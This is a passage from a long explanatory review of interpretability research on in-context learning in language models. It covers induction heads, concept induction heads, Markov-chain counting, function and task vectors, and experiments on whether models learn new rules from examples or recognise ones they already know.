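In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from two larger models and measured the models' accuracy on tasks. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn what they mean only from the examples.

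The researchers replaced the outputs of the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores by their average outputs. As a control, they did the same to equally many random heads, spread over the same layers. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (in percent, where guessing gives 50):

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% | Top 3% | Random 3% |
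| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads took away most of its ability to learn the letter pattern. The larger model kept much more of its ability, and still labelled 89% of the word pairs correctly without the top 3% of its heads.

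Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment, the gain fell by 113%, which means the examples slightly reduced accuracy. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads didn't do considerably more damage than removing random ones.

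They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the letter task, blocking the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B gave an accuracy of 65.3%, close to the effect of removing them. Blocking the top 3% in InternLM2-20B gave 61.2%, worse than removing them. A blocked head has to attend to something else and passes on irrelevant information, which is probably more disruptive than replacing its output with an average. The results support the importance of the induction pattern, but this irrelevant information may cause part of the damage.

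The result also extends to speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that reads sentences aloud when given examples of text paired with speech. Ablating the model's top induction heads completely removed the benefit of the examples.

As Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, this kind of ablation cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism. If a task needs two components in sequence, removing either one makes the model fail at the task.

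### Matching meanings and whole words

The word-pair task requires more than literal copying, since "mango shark" can be a "Foo" when neither word has appeared before. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-weight model that seem to match on more than the literal word. They wrote lines that each combined two kinds of word, such as a month and an animal, followed by a number that labelled the combination. From the end of "January bird", one head attended mostly to the label of "April fish" rather than the label of "grey bird", even though "grey bird" contains the same word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. Another head attended from a sentence in one language to the corresponding next word in another. Both heads also copied random tokens. If the stream holds a word's meaning as well as its spelling, the same comparison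 can match on either. But these are selected examples, and the researchers hadn't traced the circuits behind them.

A head that copies token by token also can't keep a phrase aligned with its translation when the two differ in length. A French phrase for potatoes may take four tokens, while the English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. Suppose "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", occurs early in a prompt and is about to occur again. The researchers patched the output of one head at the token just before the word and measured whether this made "ax", the token after next, more likely. A head that has this effect is probably copying the whole word.

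These heads are called concept induction heads. When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", an ordinary induction head attends to the word's first token, "window", while a concept induction head attends to its last token, "ane", where the residual stream holds information about the whole word.

Researchers separated the two routes in Llama-2-7B by removing each type of head in turn. The model had to continue a list of ten words with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Without concept heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without token-level induction heads, it couldn't copy nonsense but did well on the other tasks. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. When the researchers removed 32 token-level heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it, writing "comments on his lines"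 for "comments to his lines". In the same condition, Llama-3-8B copied a four-line Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the output language but kept the word. The effects of the two kinds of heads were harder to separate in Pythia-6.9B and for single-token words.

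A model writing a story needs both token-level copying and concept heads. Token-level copying lets it spell an unfamiliar surname the same way each time, and a concept head could help it keep describing a bakery after the narrator calls it "the shop".

### Estimating what usually comes next

In most texts the current token has already occurred several times, followed by different tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with Markov chains, random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Every training sequence had new transition probabilities, so a small transformer could estimate them only by counting which tokens followed which in its context.

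Take the sequence A B A C A B C A and predict what comes next. The current token is A. Earlier As had B after them twice and C once. An induction head that attends equally to these three successors outputs two thirds B and one third C, which are the observed frequencies. But three observations are too few to rule out another A. As with the urn, if all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the ideal estimate adds 1 to every count:

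p(j after i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is how often j has followed i, N_i is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of possible tokens. Here N_i = 3 and k = 3, so B gets (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, C gets 1/3 and A gets 1/6.

Two-layer transformers came close to this ideal in stages. At first they gave all tokens equal probability. Then they used the overall frequencies in the context, which in this example would give A a probability of about 1/2. After a long plateau, they switched rather suddenly to counting pairs. One-layer models never made the switch. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains whose overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned to count pairs much faster, so a mediocre solution that is easy to find can delay a better one.

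The unknown chain is a hidden theme, and the formula gives the prediction of an ideal reader who infers it. An induction circuit can reach the same prediction by counting, without considering a list of possible chains. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data and don't test how well the models perform when the prior changes. We therefore can't tell from their results how general the learned procedure is.

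Attention alone gives raw frequencies, without the extra 1 in the formula. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the beginning-of-sequence token, which many models put in front of every text, can supply it. Suppose this token stands for an even guess among the three letters and gets three times as much attention as each match. With three matches, it gets half of the total attention and adds 1/6 to each letter's probability. B gets another 2/6 from its matches, for a total of 1/2, as the formula requires.

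The same circuit can combine evidence from longer and shorter contexts. Suppose that the next token depends on the last two. An exact match for both is good evidence but rare, whereas matches for only one of them are common. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues construct, each matching token multiplies an earlier position's weight by e^β, where β depends on the network's weights. Say that one earlier place matches both tokens and continues with X, while four places match only one and continue with Y. Ignoring places that match neither, the probability of X is

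e^2β / (e^2β + 4e^β)

At β = 5 this is 97%, so the exact match determines the prediction. It falls to 65% at β = 2 and 40% at β = 1. Older language models that counted word sequences needed similar compromises because most long sequences never recur.

Trained transformers relied on partial matches when there was no opening token. When there was one, they added the constant, and also used partial matches if contexts with the same last tokens tended to continue alike. These results are all for Markov chains, so they show what induction circuits can compute, but not how much of that they do in prose.

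### Choosing among earlier occurrences

Partial matching helps when the last few tokens are enough to identify the relevant earlier occurrence. In ordinary text, the clue may be further away. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge. The writer then describes seeing the Alamo and realising how much they liked "San", where the text stops. A simple induction head would find two candidates for the next word, "Antonio" and "Francisco", and its matching rule would not favour either.

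A controlled test used sequences built from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in one chunk and "b" in the other. In harder sequences, the chunks were arranged in larger repeating groups. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 3 billion weights, learned to predict both types within the prompt, though the chunks were made of random tokens rather than natural language. Ablating all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

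Induction heads in early layers attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Over the course of the prompt, some induction heads in later layers gradually learned to attend to such tokens from the right kind of chunk. In the San Antonio text, one of these adaptive heads attended more to "Antonio", while an early head split its attention about evenly.

The information that guides the later heads seems to come from what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. The outputs of several such heads let a probe predict with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. When the researchers ablated one context-matching head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token, but almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right chunk. The context-matching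 head attended only one token back, but it could pass on information from earlier tokens because the residual stream at that position already contained some.

This comes close to a hidden theme inside the network, since the type of chunk is unobserved and determines which continuation is right. But the probe detected only whether two neighbouring chunks were the same, which is much less information than a posterior over all the types, though it may be enough for the task.

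### Does the model build a map?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that continues a pattern also uses an internal representation of the pattern's structure. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk" on a 4 × 4 grid without regard to their meanings. The prompt did not show the grid, only a random walk over it in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. As the walk grew longer, the model learned to predict valid neighbours. When the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation, the words formed a grid.

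Park and colleagues concluded that the model can do the task because it reorganises its representations. Part of their evidence was that the vectors fitted the grid best shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced both findings in Llama-3.1-8B, with about 90% of the probability on valid neighbours after some 1,000 words. But the task doesn't require a map. Any word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction circuit that repeats earlier pairs will always be right. Removing heads had these approximate effects:

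| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 85% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |

The model can therefore have the grid and still do badly. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of previous-token heads, which add information about each word's predecessor to its vector. In this walk, the predecessor is always a neighbour, so the vector for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, becomes "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. This moves the vectors of neighbouring words closer together. To check this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One such step produced a clear grid in the plot.

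This explanation has gaps, some of which the post acknowledges. Real heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it. Previous-token heads are active from the first words, but the grid becomes clear only late. The explanation also doesn't account for the slow rise in accuracy, since strict copying would be right as soon as a word appeared for the second time. Perhaps the model needs many repetitions before it stops predicting ordinary text.

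*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post by jackransome, tested the grid by removing the three directions in the model's activations that contained most of the grid's variation over repeated runs. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 of the heads that copy the previous token reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, near the chance level of 18.8%. jackransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help, but not all of it.

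The experiment shows that the model uses something in those directions, but it may not be the layout of the grid. The directions come from differences between the 16 words, so removing them may make "apple" harder to tell from "phone", and an induction head needs that distinction to find its matches. Three random directions out of 4,096 are also a weak control, because they contain almost no information about any word. A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't form a grid.

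The task makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. The grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbours, so a walk of 1,400 words contains each pair about 29 times, and nearly every pair is available to copy. A better test would use a walk that goes from "apple" to "bird" but never from "bird" to "apple". A model with a usable map should still predict "apple" after "bird", while pair copying gives no basis for that prediction. Related work by Lepori and others in 2026, which Arditi cites, found that models encode the layout in such tasks but use it poorly for other spatial reasoning. On present evidence, copying explains most of the performance, and the grid's role is uncertain.

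### How much coherence can copying explain?

Copying is a good explanation for why names and terms stay consistent. Once "Marta Lind" or a technical phrase has appeared, an induction circuit makes the same wording more likely, even if it never occurred in training. The circuit can also maintain a format. In the labelling tasks, Crosbie and Shutova saw an induction head attend from the final colon to earlier labels, mostly the correct one. The evidence for style is thinner. Counting which words usually follow which would preserve an author's favourite phrases and some punctuation habits, but the Markov-chain experiments don't test this. In the speech model, slow examples led to slower speech, but flattening the pitch of the examples had no effect on the pitch range of the output. Pouw and colleagues didn't test whether induction heads were responsible for the imitation of speed.

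Copying can also make a text worse. After "Mrs", it favours "Dursley" even when the story has moved on to Mrs Potter. Each time a passage repeats, an induction head has one more match for the same continuation, which may partly explain why models get stuck in loops at low temperatures.

Copying does even less to keep a text moving in one direction. In the passage that wandered from Marta's bakery to the harbour, Norway and salmon, almost every sentence repeated a word from the one before, so an induction head would have had plenty to match, but the story still lost its direction. Copying also can't introduce a new character or supply a fact that isn't in the context, such as Marie Curie's nationality. Inferring a task may require other mechanisms too. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work out a task from examples instead of copying an answer,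 and found that it learned in several phases, with a different circuit in each.

Model size gives another reason to doubt that large models write better stories mainly because they copy better over long distances. Olsson and colleagues found that loss fell by about 0.4 nats from the 50th to the 500th token in all of the models they trained past the sudden change, from two layers to 13 billion weights. If better long-distance copying were the main reason, we would expect a larger drop in larger models. The large models had lower loss throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The equal drops don't prove that all of these models use distant text equally well, since lowering an already low loss by the same amount may be harder.

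## Does the model form a compact record of the task?

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a good answer is "dirty", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The model learned in pretraining that "dirty" is the opposite of "clean", so it needs the examples only to work out that the task is to give opposites. If it records the task somewhere in its activations, researchers should be able to copy that record into a run without examples and have the model produce opposites.

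### Lifting the record out

Two groups did this independently in the same year. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They first replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", because a vector saved after "Corn" might already contain the answer. They ran the model up to a chosen middle layer and saved the residual stream at the last arrow, which they called a task vector. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone, with no examples, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

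The vector can override examples. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of verbs changing to the past tense but inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model did the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the record. For antonyms, the method works like this:

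1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and average the output of each head h at the last token. Call this average āₕ.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might come with "small". The model now does much worse.
3. During a shuffled run, replace one head's output with āₕ and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If "dirty" goes from 5% to 12%, the head scores 7 points.
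4. Average these scores over many tasks and keep the heads with the highest ones, which in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J meant 10 heads out of 448.

The function vector is the sum of the averages for the selected heads A:

v = Σₕ∈A āₕ

To test it, the researchers added v to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers. GPT-J then produced the right antonym 48.2% of the time. Over six tasks, its average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures leave out words that the model gets wrong even with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym within five tokens 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

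A function vector for antonyms can't simply be a fixed step from each word to its opposite. If a step leads from "hot" to "cold", repeating it should lead back to "hot", but it leads further away. The vector also has little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it works by causing later layers to find the opposite. When Todd and colleagues converted the antonym vector directly into word probabilities, the top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". A new vector built to match the original's top 100 words reached an accuracy of only 4.8%, so the original contains more than a list of related words.

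Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. To make one for "name the capital of the last country in the list", the researchers took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J got 60% right with this vector, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. The same arithmetic gave only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translations.

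### Are these heads just induction heads?

At the last token, function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, checked whether the two kinds of head are the same in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on the causal test described above. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

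But a head's induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Top induction heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile of function-vector scores, and vice versa. Ablating induction heads can therefore remove some of the heads that carry the task. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. This difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

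The results were different for the other sense of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models. Olsson and colleagues used this loss measure, so their emphasis on induction heads is mostly compatible with the new results. Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy on tasks, but they didn't exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed, so losing those heads may account for part of the drop in accuracy they found.

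These results may understate how much induction matters for tasks. The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Most of the 19 test tasks came from Todd's collection or were variations on it, and they largely concern relations a model knows from pretraining, such as countries and their capitals. Labelling "X H X H" as "Foo" may depend more on induction.

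The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores first had high induction scores and then lost them, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which fits this conjecture, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them did considerable harm. A more direct test of the conjecture would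 be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

### What the record contains

Han, Song and colleagues (2024) connect these vectors to the hidden-theme formula in *Emergence of Abstractions*. They propose that early layers infer the theme from the examples (concept encoding) and later layers apply the procedure that suits it (concept decoding).

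They first trained a small transformer on regression problems with 16 input numbers, of which only four affected the output. Those four came from one of four possible sets, and the set in use was the hidden theme. Knowing the set reduces the number of examples needed to solve a problem from up to 16 to about four. Early in training, the network's activations for the four themes overlapped, and it behaved as if all 16 numbers might matter. When the activations for one theme separated from the rest, the network began to solve that theme's problems using only the four relevant numbers. The same happened later for the other three themes. Replacing the activations in layer 5 with the average for a different theme made the error much larger, so the later layers depended on this record of the theme.

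The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks with similar inputs but different rules, such as picking out the first noun or the first verb in a sentence, or applying AND or OR to binary numbers. They tried to identify the rule behind each prompt from the ten activations most similar to its own. With one example in the prompt, the activations for all the rules overlapped with those for prompts whose answers were random. With ten examples, rules such as AND, OR and "noun" formed clearer clusters. XOR, XNOR, "adjective" and "preposition" still overlapped heavily with the random prompts, and the model generally did worse on them.

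Inserting the average activation for the right rule improved accuracy by about 14% on the word tasks but only 2% on the binary ones. Inserting the average for random answers lowered accuracy by about 15% on the word tasks and 6% on the binary ones. Further training of only the first ten layers improved accuracy more than training only the last ten, by about 37% on the word tasks and 24% on the binary ones. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that encoding is often the bottleneck. But changes to early layers affect all later layers, so better identification of the rule may not be the only cause of the improvement.

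When a task is defined by a number, the model's record of it can have a simple geometry. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied small transformers trained on tasks such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the rule is to add 4. The task vectors for different added numbers lay almost exactly on a line, and moving a vector along that line changed the number the model added, roughly in proportion. When the task instead involved points on a circle of unknown radius, the vectors lay on a smooth two-dimensional surface.

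The same work also found records of things that the prompt never mentions. For example, the correct continuation of "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," is "Ottawa", the capital of Canada, but the prompt never names Canada. The researchers ran Gemma-2-27B on a prompt that asked for calling codes and ended in "Oshawa", then copied the output of two heads in layer 24 into a run that asked for the capital of a different country. The second run often answered "Ottawa", which suggests that the heads carried the country rather than its calling code. In one set of such experiments, the capital of the copied country typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. After it, that capital was the top answer more than 40% of the time and in the top ten at least 73% of the time. A 2-billion-weight version of the model had a weaker and noisier form of this circuit.

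The theme of that prompt, however, is "name the capital of the country this place is in". Canada is closer to the state in a hidden Markov model than to a theme, because the country changes with every pair. The model has to combine the theme with a record of the current item.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, also found information about the current item and the task together. Their main task was to name an object from a description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B got 74.6% right with one example and 88.0% with 24. From roughly layer 40 onwards, its activations shared a subspace, a limited set of directions in the residual stream, in which the relations between objects stayed much the same from layer to layer. As the number of examples increased to about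 24, these relations also became more alike across prompts with different examples. According to the conference version, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, removing the subspace significantly reduced performance, and restoring it in a run with a corrupted prompt recovered performance. The researchers could also steer the answer by transferring the difference between two objects from one set of examples to another.

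### The same task in another format

If a function vector records "antonym", it should be about the same whether the prompt is a list of word pairs or a multiple-choice quiz. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in four models with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended prompts in English and in another language, and in multiple-choice prompts in English. For the same relation, the function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts.

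The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts' formats differed. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two searches found almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the two lists of top 20 heads shared none, and the two lists of top 100 shared six.

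To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. Without intervention, the model usually continued with French. They then added antonym vectors from each format. For the query "salty", the largest changes in probability were:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
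| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for sweet, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector extracted from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output an opening bracket, which is how the answers in those prompts begin. This is consistent with the earlier finding that function vectors work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues extracted theirs from open-ended prompts, and changing a prompt's wording or punctuation is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

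Concept vectors are more stable but weaker. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a relation that is already present but can't start the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads may be a rarely needed backup. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

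### A circuit that examples strengthen

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines what happens to such a mechanism as examples accumulate. In the task, arbitrary words follow either an ABA pattern, as in "lamp, river, lamp", or an ABB pattern, as in "lamp, river, river". Yang and others had earlier traced a three-stage circuit. Abstraction heads turn words into variables such as A and B, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads find the word that the predicted variable stands for.

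Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Largely the same heads were active throughout, but their effects grew, by a factor of 8.1 for the most important symbolic induction head. Wessel then supplied the missing signal from outside, by copying activations from runs with ten examples or by adding a function vector:

| Prompt and intervention | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
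| --- | --- | --- |
| One example | 17% | 57% |
| One example, all three stages patched | 88% | 93% |
| No examples | 1% | 8% |
| No examples, induction and retrieval heads patched | 56% | 73% |
| No examples, function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Same, with symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Same, with retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 29% |

The function vector can mostly replace the symbolic induction heads, but the retrieval heads are still needed to turn the rule into a word. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the induction heads worked about as well when the two prompts had no words in common, so those heads seem to carry the rule itself. In the other two models, part of the effect depended on the words. The function vector also had to be multiplied by 25, so this tests what the circuit can do with a strong signal more than what it does with the signal it normally receives. The rules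 are also very simple, though the same growth appeared in letter-string puzzles.

### Is this the hidden theme in physical form?

These records behave in several ways as a hidden theme should. They are compact, they can have a geometry that matches the theme, and when researchers move them to another prompt, the model's behavior changes. They also become clearer with more examples, as a posterior would.

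The differences between formats are a problem only for versions of the account in which the theme is the relation alone, such as "antonym", because a vector that produces brackets isn't that theme. Real documents have formats too, and an ideal predictor has to infer whether it is reading a quiz or a list, so "antonyms in a multiple-choice quiz" is also a theme in Xie's sense. It is harder to explain why the model has separate heads for the relation alone that have so little effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also cite work by Davidson and others in which different prompting methods led to different causal representations of a task. A model may therefore have several partial records of the task, and no single place where it stores the theme.

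Where the record occurs matters for coherence, because a theme that keeps a story on course has to affect every sentence. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective task and function vectors tend to occur only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. When Todd and colleagues added the English-to-French vector at every new token, GPT-J sometimes went on to translate the whole sentence, so a constant signal can guide a longer text. But the experiment doesn't show that the model maintains such a signal by itself, because the researchers supplied it.

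The model may also form the record without weighing any themes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the examples in the prompt. That sum could be enough to guide the answer, just as counting the balls drawn from an urn is enough to predict the next draw.

The hidden-theme account requires a probability for every theme. A single vector can hold such a distribution, as the belief states in Shai's small transformers did, but the usual way of extracting function vectors would hide it. Researchers average over many prompts, each with several examples of a single task, and Todd and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. An ideal reader of those prompts would already be nearly certain of the task, and averaging removes most of any remaining doubt.

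Ambiguous prompts would be more informative. "2 → 4" fits both "add 2" and "double", so an ideal reader who thought the two equally likely would continue "5 →" with 7 half the time and 10 half the time. If the model's record is a posterior, inserting it into a run with only "5 →" should give the same split, and adding another example to the prompt should shift the odds by as much as Bayes' rule requires. A record of only the most likely task would give the same answer almost every time, either 7 or 10. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) argues that language models can learn several tasks from one prompt in superposition, which makes a mixed record plausible, but its proportions would still have to match the posterior.

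## Does the model learn new rules from examples or recognise known ones?

In what researchers call task recognition, a model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows, such as giving opposites. Task learning means acquiring a mapping defined only by the examples, such as an invented code. Either can produce a right answer, so to tell them apart, researchers change the examples in ways that should disrupt one but not the other.

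### Do the labels have to be correct?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task but chose each label at random from the possible ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". If the models learned the task from how examples and labels were paired, random labels should have led to much worse performance. The researchers tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets. In nearly all cases, performance fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

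With only two labels, half of the random ones are still correct, but the researchers also tried labels that were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of examples. In the fourth, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes to the prompt mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Performance hardly improved beyond eight examples, even with correct labels. These results suggest that the model recognises known tasks, because a few inputs and a list of possible labels are enough to identify a familiar one. Wies and colleagues regard such findings as consistent with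 their theorem, in which a model can identify the theme from the inputs without correct labels.

A network with no earlier knowledge of a task can't perform it well when the labels in its examples are random. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on artificial classification problems reached 78.3% accuracy with correct labels and 49.6%, or chance, with shuffled ones. So the results with random labels apply to tasks that language models already know, not to in-context learning in general.

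### Separating the two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three kinds of label. For a film review, they might look like this:

| Labels | Example in the prompt | What the model can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "A delight from start to finish. The sentiment is positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "A delight from start to finish. The sentiment is negative" | Recognition only |
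| Abstract | "A delight from start to finish. 1" | Learning only |

Each test question used a new assignment of numbers to classes, in case a model already associated 0 with negative reviews. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and for any number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 did about 10 points better than chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did badly and extra examples didn't help them, but large models improved steeply. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT were as accurate as they were with correct labels. This helps explain Min's results, since most of those experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights. Abstract labels also worked less well on the harder task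 of judging whether one sentence follows from another than on judging sentiment.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive", but scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, never fell clearly below 50%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made the openly available LLaMA and Falcon models do significantly worse too.

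Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at using the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-weight version. When the labels in the examples were flipped, the untuned models scored as low as 31%, which is below chance and shows that they were following the flipped labels. None of the tuned models scored below chance. So tuning seems to help a model learn arbitrary labels but also to make it harder for examples to override the usual meaning of familiar ones.

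The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both throughout pretraining and found that the more they competed, the worse the in-context learning was.

But a model can handle both abstract and flipped labels without learning a new rule, because it already distinguishes positive from negative reviews and the examples only rename the two groups. The names can be assigned in only two ways, so someone who knew that the task was sentiment would need only one example. Large models needed more, presumably because the examples also had to show which distinction mattered. Reversing the labels combines two concepts the model already has, sentiment and opposites. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Wei and colleagues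 also ran a more demanding test, in which the label depended on a weighted sum of a list of numbers. Large enough models did better than chance on it, and they could not have got the weights from a familiar category.

### Tasks made of symbols

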